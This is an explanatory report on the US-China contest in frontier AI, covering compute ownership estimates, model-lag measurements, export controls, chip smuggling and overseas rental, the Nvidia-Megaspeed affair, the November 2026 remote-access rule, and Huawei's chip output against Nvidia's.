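# How a Taiwan crisis and Chinese espionage could affect US-China competition in frontier AI

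## The American lead in AI computing power

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence models. Developers in both countries depend on the same kind of specialised chip, but American companies own most of the world's stock and Chinese companies a small part. Since 2022 the US government has tried to preserve that difference by requiring licences to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese models have nonetheless stayed within months of the best American ones. Smuggling, theft and copying could all shrink the American advantage. That advantage also depends on new chips supplied through Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own, and a military crisis around the island could stop that supply.

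### What compute is and why it matters

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power available from specialised chips to train and run AI models. During training, the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, either for users or for the developer's own research. Developers also need chips for experiments, which are smaller trial runs they use to decide which ideas to test at a larger scale.

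More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and the industry has improved its models this way for years. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 processors, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The essay cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about as fast, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

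AI companies have changed how they use this hardware as they have acquired more of it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, taken together, divide their compute. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of mostly internet text, took 67% in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, post-training, which refines the model through practice and feedback on specific tasks, rises from about 5% to 55%. If the estimate is roughly right, a country that wants to keep up needs enough chips to refine models continually, run experiments and serve users all at once, and a single very large cluster built for one training run would not be enough. Qian reports that compute shortages already leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, which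 makes it harder for those companies to recruit Chinese researchers who work in the United States.

Chips are only half of the account. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on it:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of methods

A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips can match that rival if its methods get ten times as much out of each chip. Methods are also easier to transfer than hardware, because a researcher can publish a training technique or take it to a new employer. Espionage and copying therefore belong in the same discussion as chip smuggling.

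To add up chips of different makes and generations, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips, as described in its *AI Chip Owners*. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses their 16-bit performance. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is somewhat crude because it relies on the manufacturer's peak rating, and two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently in practice, depending on their memory, the network between them, the software and the task.

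### From design to data centre

Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, designs processors to sell to any customer the law allows, and AMD competes with it. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, with help from Broadcom. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium with support from Marvell and Alchip. These companies rely on others to manufacture their processors.

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the leading chips of all four. According to Epoch AI, it has about 90% of the world's capacity in the relevant generations of chip technology, known as 3 and 5 nanometre. TSMC uses lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print many copies of the processor design on a twelve-inch silicon disc called a wafer. A finished wafer costs between $16,000 and $22,000 and yields dozens of usable processor dies.

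Without fast access to data, an AI processor would sit idle most of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides that access with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. Demand has grown quickly, with Micron putting the total HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

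Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and the memory into one component. Virtually all high-end AI chips use TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Packaging cannot start until the memory has arrived, and a failure at this stage can ruin the costly die and memory. Packaging capacity has been among the tightest in the supply chain. According to industry reports compiled by Epoch AI, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected at the end of 2026.

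In the last stage, firms such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro build servers by mounting the chips on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, then ship them to data centres. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes a processor wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Installation in the data centre adds weeks or months. An interruption at the factory would therefore take some months to affect developers. A country that makes its own processors still needs both HBM and packaging to produce finished AI chips.

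### The size of the compute lead

Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies with the largest data-centre operations, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and that share had been falling. The five hyperscalers therefore owned about fourteen times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined. The total American lead in owned compute was somewhat larger, because the 71% excludes other American owners such as Elon Musk's xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave.

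Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by that date. China had roughly one million of them, while Google alone had about five million. OpenAI, which rents nearly all the chips it uses, had access to more compute than all the companies in China combined owned.

These numbers exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad and chips smuggled into China in breach of American rules, for which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Both omissions understate China's computing power. Using rated performance probably overstates it. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute by that measure, but Epoch AI cautions that Huawei's ratings may not reflect what the chips achieve in use. Data on China are also poor. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's records of computing clusters,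 treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure is opaque.

From customs records and domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. This does not contradict the ownership result, because it measures where the chips are rather than who owns them. Harithas, writing for CSIS before the end of 2025, projected a US lead of only three to one, with 14.3 million accelerators against China's 4.6 million. But he was counting chips, so a Huawei processor or a deliberately weakened Nvidia one counted as much as the best chip in the United States. He says the gap in computing power is larger.

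His more interesting claim is that national totals are the wrong thing to compare. He argues that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to match the American leaders, and that it could build clusters as large as theirs for some time yet. He has a point, because the American total overstates the compute available to the leading American developers. Much of it is used to recommend videos, place advertisements or serve other companies' customers, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the shift towards post-training and inference has weakened his claim by making the single giant training run a smaller part of what a laboratory does. Evidence on Chinese sites has weakened it too. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner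 Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Pooling China's chips would help one laboratory there at the expense of all the others, and the American leaders could keep expanding in the meantime.

Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was therefore less than a year old. A lead in computing power comes mostly from recent purchases, so a country that stopped buying chips would lose its lead quickly.

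### The model lead is a different quantity

The model lead is the number of months Chinese developers take to match the best American model. Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI's data to December 2025. A fourteen-to-one lead in compute has therefore coincided with a model lead of about seven months. Followers have an easier task because leaders must first find out what works, and some of what they learn leaks to followers.

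Estimates for 2026 vary more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models, found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It then judged GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. After Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within days of the release, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated Kimi K3's lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* at 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index of the rating company Artificial Analysis.

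Estimates from the same week therefore put the same model either five months or six weeks behind. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agentic tasks and short programming problems, which developers can train their models for. The Epoch index and CAISI's method use statistical methods from school examinations. In CAISI's version, each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting these values to all the results at once gives a model more credit for solving tasks that other models cannot.

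Public tests also favour developers who train towards them. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with American models only two months old. On CAISI's suite, which includes material developers cannot see in advance, it lagged by eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test in which the model must rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. Companies outside China also train towards tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes buying training data aimed at the benchmarks on which a company lags as standard practice across the industry.

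The subject of the test matters as well. In computer security, Kimi K3 did markedly worse than its general scores suggest. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing bodies, the leading American models achieved full control of the target program on 20 of 41 exploit tasks on average; Kimi K3 managed it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network it reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models 28.5. Yet the British institute had reported, in results that Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes, that earlier Chinese models trailed by four to seven months on security tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By November, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months back. ("Open-weight"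 means that anyone can download the model's weights; most leading Chinese models are of this type.)

The size of the lead also depends on how it is measured. The usual figure is how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. A policymaker may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model, which can be considerably longer. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would need about eleven months from then to match it on the national trend, or between eight and nine on the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone. Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models in the first months of 2026 shows a similar discrepancy. The average lag was four months and the average difference in score was eight points, but Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gains 14 points a year,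 and at that pace eight points take nearly seven months. The two measures can differ because the frontier advances in jumps, so a model can match a release from four months ago and still be far below the newest one.

Percentages are the least informative of the common measures. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar gap from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark. Neither figure shows the gap in time. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a difference of two points may hide many months of work on problems the test does not include. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark is specific to its era, so a fixed set of them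 will misjudge the gap over any long period.

Finally, estimates of how far China lags quickly go out of date. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which explains part of the wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* speculated that a lag of three to six months might grow to nine, now that Washington has tightened its rules on rented compute and American companies guard their models better against copying.

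The public evidence for 2026 suggests that American AI models lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, with the higher end more likely on tests that developers cannot prepare for. This estimate covers only released models. American companies have at times held back their strongest systems, and when they do, the true lead is longer than public tests can measure.

### Export controls from 2022 to January 2026

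Harithas stresses that the export controls are more about AI than about semiconductors. Restricting China's computing power while building up America's widens the gap between them. The Commerce Department has revised the restrictions several times.

- **October 2022.** The department requires a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the equipment to make advanced chips. Nvidia answers with the A800 and H800, which have slower connections between chips and so stay within the limits.
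- **October 2023.** New thresholds catch the A800 and H800 too. CSIS puts the number that reached China at about 790,000. Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20.
- **December 2024.** The department adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls.
- **January to May 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration issues a rule that would limit AI chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration withdraws it before companies have to comply.
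- **April to August 2025.** Washington requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales, then agrees to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying.
- **January 2026.** A new rule opens case-by-case licences for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, which until then faced a presumption of refusal. Chinese customs officials at first block the imports, according to reports that TIME cites.

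The last of these changes was large. An H200 has the same peak computing performance as an H100 but more and faster memory. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. Delivering those chips alone would have increased the compute that Chinese companies own by about 70%.

Supporters of such sales usually argue that Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will buy from Huawei instead, funding the competitor that the controls are meant to hold back. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, disagrees. It argues that Huawei already cannot meet demand, because controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese factories from producing AI chips at scale. It also argues that Beijing can guarantee Huawei customers whatever Washington does, by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Epoch AI's forecast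 that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 supports the first point, at least for now. The argument for selling would become stronger if Chinese factories obtained better chipmaking equipment.

Export controls explain only part of the American compute lead. China's share of the world's chips fell partly because American companies were buying so many, with capital spending at the largest of them growing about 70% a year. Chinese firms would have struggled to match that even without the controls.

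### Three ways to lose the lead

China can gain chips by smuggling them, renting them abroad or making its own. Because its stock is small, even a moderate gain would greatly reduce the American lead. If China had owned another million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the lead in owned compute would have fallen from fourteen to one to about seven to one. Taking a million away from the five American companies would have reduced it only to thirteen to one.

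China can also manage with fewer chips because it copies results that American companies paid to discover. A developer that trains on an American model's answers, or steals a training method, skips many of the experiments that went into them, and one that steals finished weights skips the training as well. This copying would shrink the American lead in models without changing the lead in computing power. However, the thief still needs suitable chips to run a stolen model, so stealing it doesn't reduce the computing power needed for inference.

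The United States could also lose its supply of new chips. The chips already in its data centres would keep working, but the stock would stop growing. At the growth rate of 2025, a year without new chips would leave the American stock at a third of the size it would otherwise have reached. The effect on the American lead would depend on how many chips China could still make or buy that year.

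## Smuggled and rented American chips

The fourteen-to-one American lead in owned compute excludes American chips that smugglers bring into China and those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Chinese developers rely heavily on both. Smuggling breaks American law. Renting appeared to be legal until November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced that renting more than small amounts would require a licence. An April 2026 estimate attributes about half of China's usable compute to these two sources, which would shrink the American lead to roughly five to one.

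### How controlled chips reach Chinese developers

Diversion often begins with a lawful sale to a company in a third country, after which the chips pass through one or more intermediaries to a buyer in China. C4ADS, an American non-profit that monitors such trade, also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted chips through local contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The largest category it identified was purchases through companies that hide their real owners.

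C4ADS can document only small amounts on some of these routes, such as $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some of the estimates in the billions come from comparing countries' customs records. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are shipped. If a server made in Taiwan goes to China through Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. They estimate that the suspicious trade in 2026 is worth about $11 billion or more. Epoch AI found a smaller discrepancy for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6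 billion of exports.

The same customs code also covers ordinary servers, which companies may sell to China freely. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of these servers contain AI chips, since those from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. The prices are good evidence of AI hardware but weaker evidence of smuggling, because customs totals do not show which shipments had a licence, and Washington has been willing to license some chips since January.

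Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres without bringing them into China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that the department did not make clear whether this covered a foreign data centre that only sold computing time to a Chinese customer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export controls, had earlier advised that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

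Much of the rented capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, three sites there hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

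A Chinese company can also have chips made abroad under another company's name. Washington has restricted TSMC's work for Huawei since 2020, but in 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which TSMC then stopped supplying. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how chipmakers and packaging companies should check whose designs they were manufacturing. Estimates of China's compute usually count Huawei's processors as domestic production, so they understate how much of that compute came from Taiwanese factories.

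### How much compute China can use

The most transparent estimate is from April 2026. The first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips from every source, in H100-equivalents:

| Source of compute | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign suppliers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese suppliers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
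| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

This total is much larger than Epoch AI's count of the chips that Chinese companies own, which was roughly one million at the end of 2025, because it includes smuggled and rented chips. Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips alone come to about 1.4 million, not far from Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips because nobody reports them, and rented chips because they belong to somebody else. If an American cloud company leases a cluster in Malaysia to ByteDance, Epoch AI counts the chips as American even though a Chinese company uses them.

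The five large American companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or five times ChinaTalk's total for China. That ratio slightly overstates the American lead, because both totals include some of the same rented chips.

Relative to its size, the smuggling figure is the least certain part of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end assumes that almost no smuggling has gone unnoticed. A single case can change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of an alleged scheme by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

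The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks the total by estimating how much compute China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and training runs need. It puts that need at a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million, almost exactly the result of the chip count. But the article considers any share from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million, so the close match only weakly supports the chip count.

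Later estimates are higher, partly because China kept adding chips. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about one million of it rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report. The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented, which means renting would supply more than 40% of the year's growth.

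ChinaTalk estimated in November that China rents chips equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, about a fifth of its compute, which implies a total of about six million. The newsletter's April estimate of the rented share was more than a third, but it changed its method between the two estimates, so the difference is not evidence of a decline.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. The total in H100 equivalents would be higher if some of the chips are newer, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A million H100s is above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived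 in 2026. SemiAnalysis bases its figure largely on private data that outsiders cannot check.

Estimates of how much computing power China rents are fairly close, at the equivalent of one million H100s or slightly more. Estimates of smuggling and of the total differ much more.

Rented chips also matter more to the leading Chinese developers than their share of the total suggests. They are often the newest types and sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. When ChinaTalk counts only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share rises from a fifth to a third. The newsletter also cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The developers could only have rented or smuggled these chips.

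ChinaTalk's April article doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The November view is more convincing. During training, chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the data centre, so their distance from China makes little difference.

### The Nvidia and Megaspeed affair

An outsider cannot easily tell whether a data-centre company in Southeast Asia is renting its chips to Chinese customers or sending them to China. Suspicions about one such company, Megaspeed International of Singapore, became a political scandal in late 2026. Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). It reportedly bought at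 least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and American authorities suspect it diverted some of them to China.

The New York Times first asked Nvidia about Megaspeed in September 2025. Its reporters wanted to know how close Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was to Alice Huang, who had led Megaspeed and is not related to him. Nvidia insisted that they had only a business relationship, according to *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (Mickle, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

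On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that American officials had concluded she was passing information to Beijing, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry denied. Huang told his staff on 8 November that he had been "unfaithful", and Nvidia's board opened an investigation into reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him. Three days later the Times reported that he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who worked under him. He resigned on 12 November. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), his lobbying had helped reopen the Chinese market to Nvidia in 2025.

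Huang returned within eleven days. The board first rejected his offer to come back, then reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump and Vice President Vance argued for his return. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Trump took credit in a television interview and said his administration had assured Nvidia that the return raised no national security concerns. Huang has denied that Trump pressured the board.

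On 1 December Huang testified under oath to leaders of two House committees for nearly twelve hours behind closed doors. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, which he had previously denied. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Meeks added that Huang had not specifically said Nvidia's chips were among them. However, the headline of Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) says Huang admitted that Nvidia chips ended up in China. The committees have said they will publish a transcript, which should show which account is right.

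Two days later, at a public Senate hearing, Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information, and said he had not believed she was a spy.

The public record proves neither of the two most serious allegations. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, and in late November the Commerce Department barred the company from buying advanced American technology without a licence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

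The Justice and Commerce Departments have also said jointly that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. That suggests Nvidia had concerns about the company well before the scandal, but does not prove that Nvidia knew of any diversion. A Republican senator is demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told Nvidia.

The affair has so far affected the compute balance mainly through policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department had been pressing Commerce for months to restrict the flow of American technology to China. On 16 November, four days after Huang's resignation, BIS released a rule on rented compute that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written.

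### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who knowingly supplies a foreign data centre with advanced AI chips covered by American controls needs a licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company operates. The same restrictions apply to Macau and 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

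The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million TPP. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit works out as follows:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule adds together data centres that share computing resources, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several buildings. It also covers access through intermediaries and chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that bought chips for other customers needs permission before it starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese customer. Sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks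 its customers' ownership. If the data centre refuses to answer, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that don't obtain one risk restrictions on their future purchases.

Providers do not need a BIS licence for chips they use exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank and suggest products or videos, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

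Two further provisions deal with smuggling and front companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Under the 2025 rule, chipmakers and packaging companies could sometimes clear an advanced chip for a Chinese designer by certifying it themselves. They now need a licence unless the designer belongs to an approved or authorised group. This change also affects companies outside China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers without existing approval.

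The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. BIS now argues that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but it had earlier advised that the controls didn't cover computing services. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that support as an apparent admission that BIS needed a new law. A provider that challenged the rule in court would probably cite both the earlier advice and BIS's support for the bill.

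### How much the rule could add to the American lead

ChinaTalk has modelled how far the rule could extend the American lead in compute. It estimates how much later China would reach a given level of compute with the rule than without it. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The result depends mostly on how much rented compute the rule actually stops. Each additional ten percentage points delays China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, a delay of six months would require the rule to stop a little over half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk names three things that determine this share: how much of the compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much compute reaches Chinese companies anyway. In the simplest case they multiply:

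share stopped = share covered × share without a licence × share that does not leak

Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of the remainder leaks through intermediaries. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 57%, of rented compute, which gives a delay of about six months. If BIS licensed half instead, the share would fall to 36% and the delay to about four months.

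Even a six-month delay would help the United States less than it might seem. The Institute for Progress expected China's compute to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in a year. At that pace, a six-month delay would leave China with about 28% less compute than it would otherwise have, which would turn an American lead of five to one into roughly seven to one. The American lead in models would probably grow by less than six months. ChinaTalk expects the gap in models to be narrower than the gap in compute, because Chinese developers can also learn from American models or steal them.

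The exemption for recommender systems could weaken the rule considerably. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from a single customer that has a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this customer is ByteDance. Recommending videos is central to that business. The rule exempts ranking and suggesting content but not generating it. The same chips can do both, so BIS has to decide how to check what a tenant runs on them.

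BIS may also be reluctant to enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote. It will review applications case by case and has published no criteria for deciding them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faces accusations that he stalled earlier action against diversion, and the president pressed for Huang's reinstatement a week after the rule appeared. BIS now processes licences more slowly, although delays might restrict China as effectively as refusals would.

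Suppliers have already become more cautious. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, before the rule appeared. Nvidia has since reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues also cite reports that banks have suspended loans for related projects and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing some shipments to Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

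These reactions will probably delay China's expansion somewhat even if enforcement is weak, though suppliers could return if BIS grants most of the licences. Smuggling may be harder to stop. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States, which licence requirements for Southeast Asia would not prevent.

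## Stolen chipmaking technology and China's own AI chips

Chinese companies that smuggle or rent American chips still depend on them, and Washington can make smuggling and renting harder. China would end that dependence if it produced its own AI chips in large numbers. Chinese companies have acquired some of the necessary knowledge by stealing it or hiring people who had it. Yet Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei and its suppliers mostly lack machines and factory experience, which are much harder to steal than documents.

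### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. By number alone, Huawei would reach a quarter of Nvidia's output. But the average Nvidia chip this year has the rated performance of almost four H100s, and the average Ascend has that of about 0.6. Total output is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each:

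Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.59 ≈ 0.88 million H100-equivalents

Nvidia: 5.9 million × 3.9 ≈ 23 million H100-equivalents

Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each about a seventh as fast, so its total output of computing power is just under 4% of Nvidia's. To match Nvidia without improving its chips, it would have to make about 39 million a year. If it doubled both the number and the speed of its chips, it would reach only 15% of Nvidia's output for 2026.

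These numbers are uncertain, but Huawei's share stays at or below 6% across Epoch AI's full range of estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result using deliberately generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

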